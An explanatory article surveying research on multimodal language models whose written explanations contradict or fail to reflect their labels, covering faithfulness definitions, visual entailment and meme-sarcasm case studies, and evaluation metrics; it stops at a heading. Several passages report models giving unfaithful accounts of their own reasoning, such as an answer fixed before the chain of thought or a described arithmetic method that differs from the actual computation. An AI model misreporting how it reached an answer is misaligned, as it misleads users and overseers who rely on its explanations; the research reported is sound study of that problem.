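# When multimodal language models contradict their own explanations, and what this does to user trust

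## Labels, explanations and the ways they can disagree

A multimodal large language model (multimodal LLM) takes images or video as well as text and produces text. Many papers call it a vision-language model, or VLM. People use such models to answer questions about photographs, sort social media posts and check claims against pictures. The output often consists of a label and an explanation. The label is the model's answer, such as a class, a multiple-choice option or a verdict on a claim. The explanation is the text offered in support of the label. Readers tend to take the explanation as the reason for the label, but it may not be. A model may label a claim false and then generate a paragraph supporting the claim. It may also produce an explanation that is consistent with the label but leaves out something the label depended on.

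### How a model produces both

Most multimodal LLMs share a basic design, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) describe in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*. A neural network called a vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors. These go before the vectors for the words of the prompt, and a language model processes the whole sequence. Each item in the sequence is called a token. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token corresponds roughly to a patch of the image. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model that also processes image and text tokens in a single sequence but generates only text tokens.

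A multimodal language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the prompt and all the text generated so far. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on drafting reports from chest X-rays, states this rule. The label is a short part of the generated text, so one network produces both the label and the explanation from the same input by the same procedure, without a separate classifier or explainer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *From Plausible to Actionable* that genuine introspection is unlikely, because the model has no extra information about its own prediction process when it generates the explanation.

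The label can come before or after the explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) denotes the explanation-first order as IQ → Ea and the label-first order as IQ → aE, where I is the image, Q the question, E the explanation and a the answer. A series of reasoning steps that precedes the final answer is called a chain of thought, while an explanation that follows the label is called a post-hoc explanation.

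### Why neither order guarantees agreement

Write x for the image and question together, a for the label and e for the explanation. When the label comes first, the probability of a whole response is

P(a, e | x) = P(a | x) × P(e | x, a)

The first factor does not contain e, so the label cannot depend on the explanation, which has not been generated yet. The explanation depends on both the image and the label, which is now part of the text. Agreement requires the second factor to put almost all its probability on explanations that support a. Training makes this more likely, but nothing in the procedure enforces it.

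When the explanation comes first, the factors change places:

P(e, a | x) = P(e | x) × P(a | x, e)

Now the explanation can influence the label. But the second factor still depends on x, which includes the image, the wording of the question, the order of the options and any hint in the prompt. Any of these can lead the model to a label that the explanation doesn't support.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has to choose between the labels "cat" and "dog". Its explanation supports "cat" in 80% of responses, and the label is "cat" in 95% of those. The explanation supports "dog" in the other 20%, and the label is "dog" in 90% of those. The model then contradicts itself in 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%, of responses. Always taking the most probable token would not prevent every contradiction, because the most probable label after an explanation may not be the one the explanation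 supports.

Both kinds of slip occur in practice. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model they had further trained on human-written explanations, what some orange vehicles at an airport were for. When the model gave the label first, it chose the correct option, "air traffic", but its explanation described the vehicles as shuttles for passengers. "Shuttle" and "passengers" were two of the wrong options.

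*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested whether irrelevant cues in the input could sway a model's answers. In one case, the model explained its reasoning before answering which of two objects was nearer the camera. Its chain of thought put the refrigerator farther away than the door, but the next sentence concluded, with no reason given in the text, that the refrigerator was nearer.

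Changing the order of the label and the explanation can also change the label, because a label written after the explanation depends on it. Liang and colleagues changed only this order in the prompt and counted how often the label stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another small open model, the label stayed the same on 91.5% of easy questions in A-OKVQA, a test that requires general knowledge about a picture. In a second test, the model had to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. When the correct label was "contradiction", the two orders gave the same label on only 58.1% of items. After further training on explanations, they did so on 93.5%.

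Liang and colleagues treat such stability as a sign that explanations reflect the model's reasoning, but their own results show that a fixed bias can also produce it. On one matching task, LLaVA's labels agreed across the two orders 98.7% of the time but were right only 0.8% of the time, because the model almost always chose the first image. The measure also compares labels only with each other, not with the accompanying explanations.

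It also matters when a researcher reads the label. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, point out that a label read immediately and a label read after reasoning are different conditional events. They added "Let me think step by step." to science questions but scored the label before Qwen2.5-VL-7B had generated any steps. Accuracy fell from 80.76% to 45.48%, then recovered to 75.24% when they let the model generate its reasoning first. The scoring caused the drop, not a loss of knowledge, so anyone who compares a model's "immediate" answer with its reasoned one has to rule out this artefact first.

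Even when a model writes its explanation before its label, the label can still depend little on the explanation. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) diagram two routes from the model's internal features to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one around it. Evidence for the second route comes from text-only models. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations just before the chain of thought began. The classifiers predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the direction a classifier had found often flipped the answer, which suggests that the early signal helps cause the answer.

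Multimodal models also tend to settle on an answer early, though less so after training for reasoning. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), when the models answered correctly, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B reached its final answer after an average of 1.30 reasoning steps, and the reasoning version after 4.78. Later steps rarely changed either version's answer.

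### Five properties to keep apart

A label can be right or wrong, and its explanation can be good or bad in several unrelated ways. Five terms cover the ground:

- Correctness: the label matches the right answer.
- Label–explanation consistency: the explanation, read on its own, supports the label that the model gave.
- Grounding: what the explanation states about the image is true of the image.
- Faithfulness: the explanation truly reports what the label depended on.
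- Plausibility: the explanation convinces a reader, whatever produced the label.

Terms vary between papers. Uppaal and colleagues call grounding "visual faithfulness", and He and colleagues call it "visual fidelity". They measure it by breaking an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and calculating the share to which a second model answers "yes". Researchers usually measure consistency by the share of responses in which the label follows from the explanation, called the consistency rate. To decide whether the label follows, they often use a judge model, a second language model that scores the first model's outputs.

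An invented example shows how the terms differ. A photograph shows a bakery at dusk. The sign on the door reads CLOSED, the lights inside are on while someone cleans, and a dark awning hangs over the window. The model is asked whether the shop is open or closed. The table stipulates what each label depended on, which nobody could find out from the response alone.

| Label and explanation | What the label depended on | Correct | Consistent | Grounded | Faithful |
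|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed. The sign on the door reads CLOSED." | The sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Closed. The sign on the door reads CLOSED." | "Closed" was the first option in the list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Closed. A metal shutter covers the window." | The awning, which the model's internal features represented as a shutter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Open. The lights are on inside." | The lights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
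| "Open. The sign on the door reads CLOSED." | The lights | No | No | Yes | No |

The response about the shutter is consistent but describes the image incorrectly. It is still faithful, because the model chose the label after misreading an awning. The second response about the sign is consistent and describes the image accurately, but it is unfaithful, because the model would have chosen "closed" with any sign on the door. Only the last row contains a contradiction that a reader could spot in the text.

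Plausibility has no column because it depends on the reader. The shutter will convince only someone who cannot see the photograph. Expertise matters too. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical terms in a medical explanation may persuade a lay reader where a doctor would notice flawed reasoning. A plausible explanation of a wrong label encourages overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

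### What counts as faithful

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a short opinion paper about language systems in general. In it, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and complain that researchers keep conflating the two. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the system made the prediction.

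People's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people perform better does not measure it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though no highlight showed what the prediction depended on.

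They also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation always simplifies what a model computed, so a determined critic can find some input where it doesn't match the computation. They thought it more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input.

The definition doesn't specify how to test for faithfulness, and Balasubramanian and colleagues list several methods in use. Some researchers check whether an explanation helps to predict the model's behaviour on related questions. Others alter the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes, or plant a misleading cue and check whether the explanation mentions it. The percentages of "faithful" explanations reported in two papers may therefore measure quite different things.

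### An early demonstration of contradictory explanations

Contradictions in model-written explanations predate today's multimodal LLMs. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tried to provoke them in a text-only model. The task was to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model generated an explanation, and a second network then derived the label from the explanation alone, so P(a | x, e) in the notation above became P(a | e). The input could therefore affect the label only through the explanation. The second network found the right label for 96.83% of the explanations in its test set.

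Camburu and colleagues looked for contradictions between two explanations from the same model. They trained a reverse model to reconstruct the hypothesis from the premise and the explanation. They then created statements that contradicted each of the original model's explanations, either by deleting "not" or by switching sentence patterns, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". For each contradictory statement, the reverse model generated a hypothesis that might elicit it, and they ran the original model on that hypothesis. They counted a case only if the new explanation matched one of the contradictory statements word for word.

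One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he was outside in the snow, the model output "entailment" and the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. For the reverse model's hypothesis, that he was outside, the same model output "contradiction" and the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

From 9,824 test items, the procedure found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs, a success rate of about 4.51%. This figure is better read as a lower bound, because the search was simple and counted only exact matches. However, three attempts to find contradictions by manual scanning found none, so ordinary users might rarely have encountered one. To show why contradictions could matter, the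 researchers gave the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that explains, "The car accelerates because there are people crossing the intersection." Few passengers would accept a car that might give such an explanation.

Camburu and colleagues noted that a contradiction between two explanations does not prove that either is unfaithful. Suppose a model's explanation for one question is that there is a dog in the image, and for another question about the same image that there is no dog. One explanation may be unfaithful, but the model may instead have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. In that case, both explanations are faithful and the error is in the model's perception.

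### Self-consistency is not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) turned this caution into a general argument in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Under the 2020 definition, faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process inside the model, which the usual tests don't examine. These tests edit the input or the chain of thought, run the model again and compare outputs, so they can only establish self-consistency, meaning that the model's outputs fit together. Parcalabescu and Frank call this a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness, because the answer and the explanation may come from different computations even when they match. Even if a model passes, another edit might expose an inconsistency that earlier ones missed.

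They backed the argument by running existing tests on the same eleven text-only models. On one dataset, the share of LLaMA 2-7b's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, scored either 0% or 100% on most tests of its chains of thought. It hardly ever changed its answer after an edit, so it passed every test that counts a changed answer as a failure and failed every test that counts an unchanged answer as one. Each test could capture a different part of faithfulness, but because the results disagree this much, no single score can be read as the faithfulness of a model. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and they class it as a measure of self-consistency too.

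Herrewijnen and colleagues add a practical objection to tests that edit the input. Language models can change their answers because of a missing comma, or give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. A changed answer may therefore reflect this instability and reveal little about the explanation.

Looking inside a model can uncover what such tests miss. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One internal path approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, however, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible and consistent with the correct answer but unfaithful to the computation, so comparing the answer with the explanation would not have raised suspicion. The technique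 is laborious, and by Anthropic's own account it captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

Explanations can still be useful evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a second model, given the first model's answer to one question, could predict its answer to a related one. Predictions improved when the second model also had the first model's explanation, and by more than with explanations from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones. This evidence still comes from outputs, but it fits the idea that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation can carry information about a model's behaviour and still be an unreliable account of any single label.

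When a label contradicts its explanation, the explanation therefore cannot be a full account of the label. Anyone can verify the contradiction by reading the response, but readers cannot tell from it what caused the mismatch. The explanation may reflect an analysis that some other influence overrode at the last step, or it may have had no bearing on the label at all. Agreement is harder to interpret, as the two identical responses about the bakery sign illustrate. Training that raises a model's consistency rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. The rate rises equally whether labels come to depend on the reasoning or the model learns to write reasoning that suits a label already settled.

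## Llama 3.2 Vision: the label says "contradiction", the explanation says the claim is true

In visual entailment, a model receives an image and a sentence (the hypothesis) and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the image gives enough evidence that the sentence is true, "contradiction" if it gives enough evidence that the sentence is false, and "neutral" if it does neither. The three labels have plain meanings, so a reader can often tell, without seeing the image, that a label doesn't match its explanation. For example, an explanation that affirms the sentence supports only "entailment".

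In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) tested Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters. To collect explanations, they asked for a label and then a brief justification. One hypothesis was "A woman carrying a stick", which the dataset labels as entailment. The model answered "Contradiction" but explained that the image gave "sufficient evidence to confirm that the woman is indeed carrying a stick".

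The model chose the label "contradiction", but its explanation closely paraphrases the prompt's definition of entailment. The label came first, so it could have influenced the explanation, but it evidently had little effect here.

Pitta and colleagues also changed the order in which the prompt listed the three class names. Order A was entailment, contradiction, neutral, and order B was contradiction, neutral, entailment. The table summarises the model's responses to the stick hypothesis and two others.

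| Hypothesis (reference label) | Response with order A | Response with order B |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman carrying a stick" (entailment) | Contradiction: the image confirms that she is carrying a stick | Entailment: she is holding a stick |
| "Woman wearing nothing sewing her thumb" (contradiction) | Neutral: it is unclear what she is doing or wearing | Contradiction: she is wearing a plaid shirt and using a sewing machine |
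| "a plane is flying" (entailment) | Contradiction: the image shows a person on a swing | Neutral: the image shows a person on a swing and gives no information about planes |

Only the first response about the stick contradicts itself. The explanation for the sewing picture fits its "neutral" label, although that label is wrong according to the reference. Pitta and colleagues consider the explanation reasonable because the picture doesn't make clear whether the woman is sewing her thumb. This is a little generous, because the explanation describes the picture poorly. The hypothesis also claims that she is wearing nothing, and if the plaid shirt is really there, her clothing is clear.

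In the plane example, each explanation fits its label, but neither label matches the reference. If the picture shows a person on a swing, the reference label is probably wrong.

### Where the reference labels come from

These examples come from e-SNLI-VE, a dataset of more than 430,000 image–sentence pairs with human-written explanations. Many of its labels date from SNLI, an older text-only dataset that paired photo captions with hypotheses. Researchers created the visual version by replacing each caption with its photograph and keeping the label. But a photograph usually contains more information than a caption. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a caption about a man and woman getting married, with the hypothesis that they are inside a church. The caption leaves this open, so the label was "neutral". Other captions for the same photograph mention sunlight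 and an open-air wedding, so "neutral" is wrong for the image.

*e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) reports errors in 30.6% of 150 neutral items checked. When Kayser and colleagues had crowdworkers relabel the neutral items in the validation and test sets, 39% of the labels changed.

Some items have no clear answer even after careful checking. Three members of Do and colleagues' team independently labelled 100 random items, and all three agreed on only 54. They often disagreed about whether a face showed the emotion named in the hypothesis, or whether a word such as "crowded" applied.

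Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, collected five new labels for each of 225 image-hypothesis pairs. The majority of the new labels matched the e-SNLI-VE label for 83% of contradiction items, 69% of entailment items and 71% of neutral items. All 225 pairs had been labelled neutral in the text-only dataset, so their labels were especially likely to change when an image replaced the caption, and agreement across the full dataset may well be higher. For one photograph with the hypothesis "A hunter is posing with his dog", two people chose "neutral", two chose "contradiction" because the man was shooting, not posing, and one chose "entailment".

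The model is therefore not always wrong when its label differs from the reference. A conflict between its label and its own explanation is easier to judge because it doesn't involve the reference.

### Reordering the class names

Pitta and colleagues ran the test set with all six orders of the class names and asked only for a label. They used settings that remove random variation, so any change in a label came from the order. Accuracy over the six orders was 41%. A model that always answered "contradiction", the most common reference label, would have scored about 39%.

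The model gave the same label in all six orders for 7,106 items. It gave two different labels for 6,647 items and all three for 964, so the order affected the label for more than half of the test set. Accuracy fell to 33.7% when an item counted as correct only if at least four of its six labels were right.

In the two orders with detailed results, the model also chose "entailment" and "neutral" more often when they came last. It answered "entailment" for 57.1% of items with order A, where that class came first, and for 82.7% with order B, where it came last. "Neutral" fell from 33.4% to 10.8% when it moved from last place to the middle. Pitta and colleagues suggest a recency effect, in which the last class name has more influence on the answer.

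An unstable label probably makes contradictions with the explanation more likely, though the study didn't test this. If the explanation depended only on the image and the hypothesis, it would support the same label in all six orders. Each item with two labels would then produce at least one contradictory response, and each item with three labels at least two, for a total of at least 8,575 contradictions in 88,302 responses (9.7%). If the explanation always adapted to the label before it, there would be no contradictions.

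In the published examples, the explanation about the stick hardly changed when the label did, but the explanation about the sewing changed with its label. An explanation that changes with the label avoids a contradiction, but it is still unfaithful if it describes only the picture and the order of the class names determined the label.

Pitta and colleagues didn't count how often the label and explanation disagreed, so the rate of contradictions is unknown. They tested only one model and ran each experiment once. They also chose their examples from items whose label changed with the order, so the stick example can't show how common the problem is.

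The mismatch may also arise because the answer the model generates can differ from the option to which it assigns the highest probability, a possibility Pitta and colleagues acknowledge. In *Atomic Visual Entailment*, Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026) recorded both kinds of label for two newer models and note that the two can differ. Nobody has checked whether "entailment" was the more probable label in the stick example.

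### Explaining a black image

To find out how much the model relied on the pictures, Pitta and colleagues replaced them all with black images. The model answered "entailment" for 84% of items with order A and 90% with order B, and "contradiction" for no more than 1% with either. Its accuracy was 36.0% and 36.9%, close to the 35.4% that always answering "entailment" would score. With the real photographs, accuracy was only 8.5 and 4.4 percentage points higher.

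The model also described scenes it had not been shown. For the hypothesis "2 basketball players", its explanation mentioned two people in basketball jerseys. For a man washing dishes indoors, it described a person in front of a sink. In both cases the label was "entailment" and the explanation supported it, so checking whether the two agreed would not have caught these errors.

These results also make the stick example harder to interpret. The model may have detected the stick in the picture and still produced the wrong label, or it may have taken the stick from the hypothesis, as it evidently did with the basketball players. In the second case, the explanation would be true of the picture without being based on it.

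Newer models can also describe images that aren't there. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by asking questions about images without supplying any. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most did so 90–100% of the time. The setup differs slightly from the black-image test, in which the model did receive an image.

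*To See or To Please* (2026), a closer comparison, tested nine multimodal LLMs on blank images. Their rates of made-up answers ranged from 1.1% to 99.4%, so the behaviour is not inevitable. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could tell blank images from real ones at every layer. The models therefore encoded the absence of a picture, although the test doesn't show whether they used this information to choose an answer.

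### Why similarity to human explanations misses the problem

Pitta and colleagues scored the model's explanations with BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to one written by a person. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe it, a language model first turns each token of both texts into a vector that reflects its context. Let h₁, …, hₘ be the vectors for the human explanation and e₁, …, eₙ those for the model's explanation, all scaled to length 1. The score matches each token with the most similar token in the other text:

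R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · eⱼ)

P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (hᵢ · eⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

R is high when the model's explanation covers the content of the human one, and P is high when it adds little else. F1 combines the two.

Without additional training, the model's explanations of the real photographs had F1 scores of 0.866 and 0.869 with the two orders. Its explanations of black images scored slightly higher, at 0.871 with both. After Pitta and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on e-SNLI-VE, the score for real photographs rose to 0.892.

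It is hard to tell how large this improvement is. Zhang and colleagues found that scores tend to fall within a narrow range, and they suggest rescaling them against the average for unrelated sentences, which Pitta and colleagues don't report. Rescaling wouldn't change the ranking, however, so the model without fine-tuning would still score slightly higher with black images than with photographs.

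BERTScore cannot detect when an explanation contradicts its label because its formulas don't include the label. If the model had answered "Entailment" in the stick example with the same explanation, the score would be the same. The contradictory response might score well, because the human explanation is supposed to support the reference label, "entailment", and so probably affirms that the woman is carrying a stick, as the model's explanation does.

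The score can also miss a contradiction between the two explanations. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews evidence that scores of this type stay relatively high when a sentence is negated. For example, "she is carrying a stick" and "she is not carrying a stick" differ by only one word.

BERTScore also doesn't closely match human ratings of explanations. Kayser and colleagues compared the two on explanations from four older models and found a rank correlation of only 0.189 on e-SNLI-VE, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One difficulty is that good explanations for the same answer can have little in common. If the question is whether a girl is happy, "she has a big smile on her face" and "her team just scored a goal" can both justify the answer "yes".

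### The wrong labels that e-ViL leaves out

For the e-ViL benchmark, Kayser and colleagues had human raters first answer the original question, then judge whether the model's explanation justified the answer. Raters chose "no", "weak no", "weak yes" or "yes", scored as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A rater who read the stick response would presumably choose "no".

However, e-ViL would never show that response to a rater. For each model and dataset, Kayser and colleagues sampled 300 items, all of which the model had labelled correctly. They calculated the overall score as

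S_O = S_T × S_E

where S_T measures performance on the task (accuracy, for e-SNLI-VE) and S_E is the average rating of explanations for correct labels. This is equivalent to giving every explanation of a wrong label a score of zero. The aim was to prevent a model from doing well by producing a few good explanations while neglecting the task. Kayser and colleagues describe it as a simplification to assume that an explanation is always false when it justifies an incorrect answer.

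The rule gives different kinds of failure the same score. The contradictory response about the stick would receive zero, and so would the "neutral" response about the sewing, even though its explanation fits its label. Both responses about the plane would also receive zero, although the reference label is doubtful. The best model in the original benchmark labelled 79.5% of e-SNLI-VE items correctly, so the rule excluded about a fifth of its explanations from rating. Llama 3.2 Vision with order A was right 44.5% of the time, so the rule would exclude more than half of its explanations.

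An explanation can also contradict a correct label, which would lower the ratings. But the published results don't separate these contradictions from explanations that are merely weak. Raters marked 28.7% of the generated explanations for e-SNLI-VE as insufficient justification, a category that could include both.

### Results from newer models

Newer open models perform better on visual entailment, though their accuracy still depends on the wording of the prompt. Vethiappan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on SNLI-VE, the version without the corrected labels. Without fine-tuning, the best single method reached 76.5% accuracy. Asking for visual evidence before the label lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to 72.3% with one method and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's from 70.9% to 74.8% with another.

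These models still have trouble recognizing when a sentence contradicts a picture. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open models on their 225 items, and the best matched the human majority on 61.8% of the pictures. The models were right on 81–100% of items where the majority chose "entailment", but on only 4–42% where it chose "contradiction". Like Llama 3.2 Vision, they tended to accept the sentence.

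The order of the label and explanation can greatly affect a model's score on these items. Liang and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines the share of contradictions a model finds with the share of its "contradiction" labels that are right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.2% when it explained first and 52.1% when it gave the label first, the order used in the stick example. Explaining first does not help every model, as LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.4% that way and 75.6% when it gave the label first. After fine-tuning on explanations, both models scored above 83% in either order.

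Fine-tuning also raised Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy to 83.3%. Pitta and colleagues used only order A for this. They expect the fine-tuned model to be less sensitive to order, but they didn't test that, and they didn't check whether its explanations supported its labels. None of the three 2026 studies of visual entailment counted contradictions between labels and explanations either.

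## Meme classifiers that call a meme sarcastic and then explain that it is not

A meme that combines a picture with a caption often means something other than what its words state. To decide whether it is sarcastic, a model has to judge what the person who posted it meant. Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, tested how well multimodal LLMs detect sarcasm and other figurative meaning, such as metaphor and exaggeration. They found a contradiction like the one in Llama 3.2 Vision's response about the woman with the stick. They also had people rate whether the models' explanations fitted their labels.

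The study covered eight open models from the Aya Vision, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL families, ranging from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The memes came from three datasets. FigMemes contains political memes from the message board 4chan, labeled for six types of figurative meaning. Memotion 2 is labeled for sarcasm, and MET-Meme for metaphor.

The prompt defined one type of figurative meaning, and the model had to say whether the input contained it and explain why it chose that label. It had to respond with a JSON object, which stores data in named fields. The "label" field came first and contained "Yes" or "No", and the "explanation" field followed.

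### The Success Kid meme

One meme shows Success Kid, a popular picture of a baby with a determined expression, and the words "Planning Like A Boss". Zhou and colleagues describe it as motivational, with no sarcastic meaning. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had the best average detection score of the eight models, labelled it sarcastic and then generated an explanation that the meme contains no sarcasm.

The model had already written the label "Yes" when it generated the explanation, and the prompt had asked it to justify that label. Both should have favoured an explanation that defended "Yes", but the model explained why the meme was not sarcastic. The explanation was the only field left, so the format gave the model little opportunity to correct the label. A program that reads only the label would count this meme as sarcastic, while a person who reads only the explanation would conclude that it is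 not.

Zhou and colleagues paraphrase this explanation, so its exact wording is unknown. They ran each experiment five times but don't say whether the contradiction recurred.

### A bias towards "Yes"

They trace the error to the models' strong tendency to find figurative meaning in memes. In one test, the models had to decide on all six FigMemes types at once. In the reference, 495 of the memes have no figurative label, but the largest model in each family left very few of these unlabeled and gave most of them one to three labels.

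The overall results of that test show how many labels the models assigned. In the table, recall is the share of reference labels that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reference. The model's average number of labels per meme is the reference average, 0.93, multiplied by recall and divided by precision.

| Source of labels | Recall | Precision | Average labels per meme |
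|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 32B | 83.5% | 24.6% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.5% | 24.4% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.1% | 28.2% | 2.7 |
| Reference | | | 0.93 |

The sarcasm results are just as lopsided. In the Memotion 2 sample, 696 of 1,500 memes count as sarcastic. A program that answered "Yes" every time would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 46.4%, which gives an F1 score of

2 × 0.464 × 1 / (0.464 + 1) = 63.4%

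The eight models had F1 scores between 62.6% and 63.5%, and none did noticeably better than a program that ignored the memes. These scores don't prove that any model always answered "Yes", because other combinations of precision and recall can produce the same F1.

The bias is weaker for some other types. When detecting contrast, where a meme sets two things against each other, the models scored between 56.7% and 78.0% on FigMemes, while always answering "Yes" would score 40.9%.

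Zhou and colleagues removed either the caption or the picture to find out what triggers the bias. The three largest models then assigned fewer labels, regardless of the reference labels, and did better on the 495 memes with no figurative meaning. The prompt never used the word "meme", so the combination of a picture and embedded text seems to be enough to make "Yes" more likely.

This suggests that the Success Kid contradiction may arise because the format of the input pushes the label towards "Yes", while the explanation depends more on the meme's content. If so, contradictions should be most common on memes without figurative meaning. The study doesn't report a count that would test this.

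Newer models also over-detect sarcasm, at least in speech. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested two multimodal models on English and Mandarin recordings and found that expressive speech raised false positives without helping the models detect more real sarcasm. Changing only pitch and pauses produced false positive rates of up to 60%, although neither change matched how sarcastic speakers in the recordings sounded. Gemini 3 Flash Preview showed the same pattern.

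### An invented reading that fits the label

Gemma 3 12B also labelled the Success Kid meme sarcastic, but its explanation was consistent with the label. It wrote that the baby's expression "contrasts humorously with the often chaotic reality of planning". Nothing in the meme refers to chaos. Zhou and colleagues use the term over-interpretation for cases where a model justifies a positive label with a far-fetched or exaggerated aspect of the meme.

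Gemma's response would pass a test of whether the label and explanation agree, and Qwen's would fail. But Qwen's response is arguably safer for a user, because its explanation of the meme is correct and the contradiction shows the user that something is wrong. Gemma's label and explanation are both wrong, with no contradiction to alert the user.

Agreement between the label and the explanation is therefore a poor target on its own. A developer could make Qwen's response consistent by changing the label to "No" or by replacing the explanation with one like Gemma's. Both changes would raise the consistency rate equally, but only changing the label would make the answer correct.

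A model can misread a meme even when its label is correct and its explanation supports the label. One meme shows water spilling away before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to take in information. All the models correctly labelled it metaphorical but missed the spill. The published explanation describes the picture as symbolising how information is "absorbed and processed", which is nearly the opposite of the intended meaning.

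### What the human ratings measured

For the human evaluation, Zhou and colleagues sampled 90 memes, 30 from each dataset. Two raters scored the models' explanations on seven criteria, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Two of the criteria concern the label:

- Relevance: whether the explanation gives concrete reasons for applying this label to this meme.
- Consistency: whether it fits the label and avoids contradicting itself.

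The other five concern the meme. They cover whether the explanation conveys the poster's intended meaning, is a suitable length, includes the important parts of the picture, includes the important parts of the text, and contains nothing made up. The study calls the last one faithfulness, but it corresponds to grounding.

The raters were the paper's first author and a student assistant, who compared notes after the first 15 memes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79. The formula is

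κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of matching ratings and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.79 is high. It pools all the ratings, however, and doesn't show how well the two agreed on consistency in particular.

All eight models scored higher on consistency than on relevance. Their explanations usually fitted the label but often lacked evidence for it, such as what the supposed sarcasm was mocking. Most models scored lowest on conveying the intended meaning, and three of them averaged below 2, the midpoint of the scale. Qwen2.5-VL-72B led in detection, but the raters scored its explanations about the same as those of the 32-billion-parameter version or slightly lower on everything except made-up content, where it did better.

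These averages can't show how often a model flatly contradicted its label. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's mean consistency over 90 memes is 3.6. It may have scored 4 on 81 memes and 0 on the other nine, a serious failure in one of every ten responses. It may also have scored 4 on 54 memes and 3 on the other 36, with no serious failures. In general, with a mean of m, up to a fraction 1 − m/4 of the responses could have scored 0. Zhou and colleagues don't report the distribution of scores. Their criterion also combines two faults, since an explanation can lose points for contradicting the label or for contradicting itself.

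The sample may also understate the problem. It included memes from FigMemes only if they had exactly one type of figurative meaning, so it left out the 495 memes on which the bias towards "Yes" does the most damage.

### Good explanations for labels that differ from the reference

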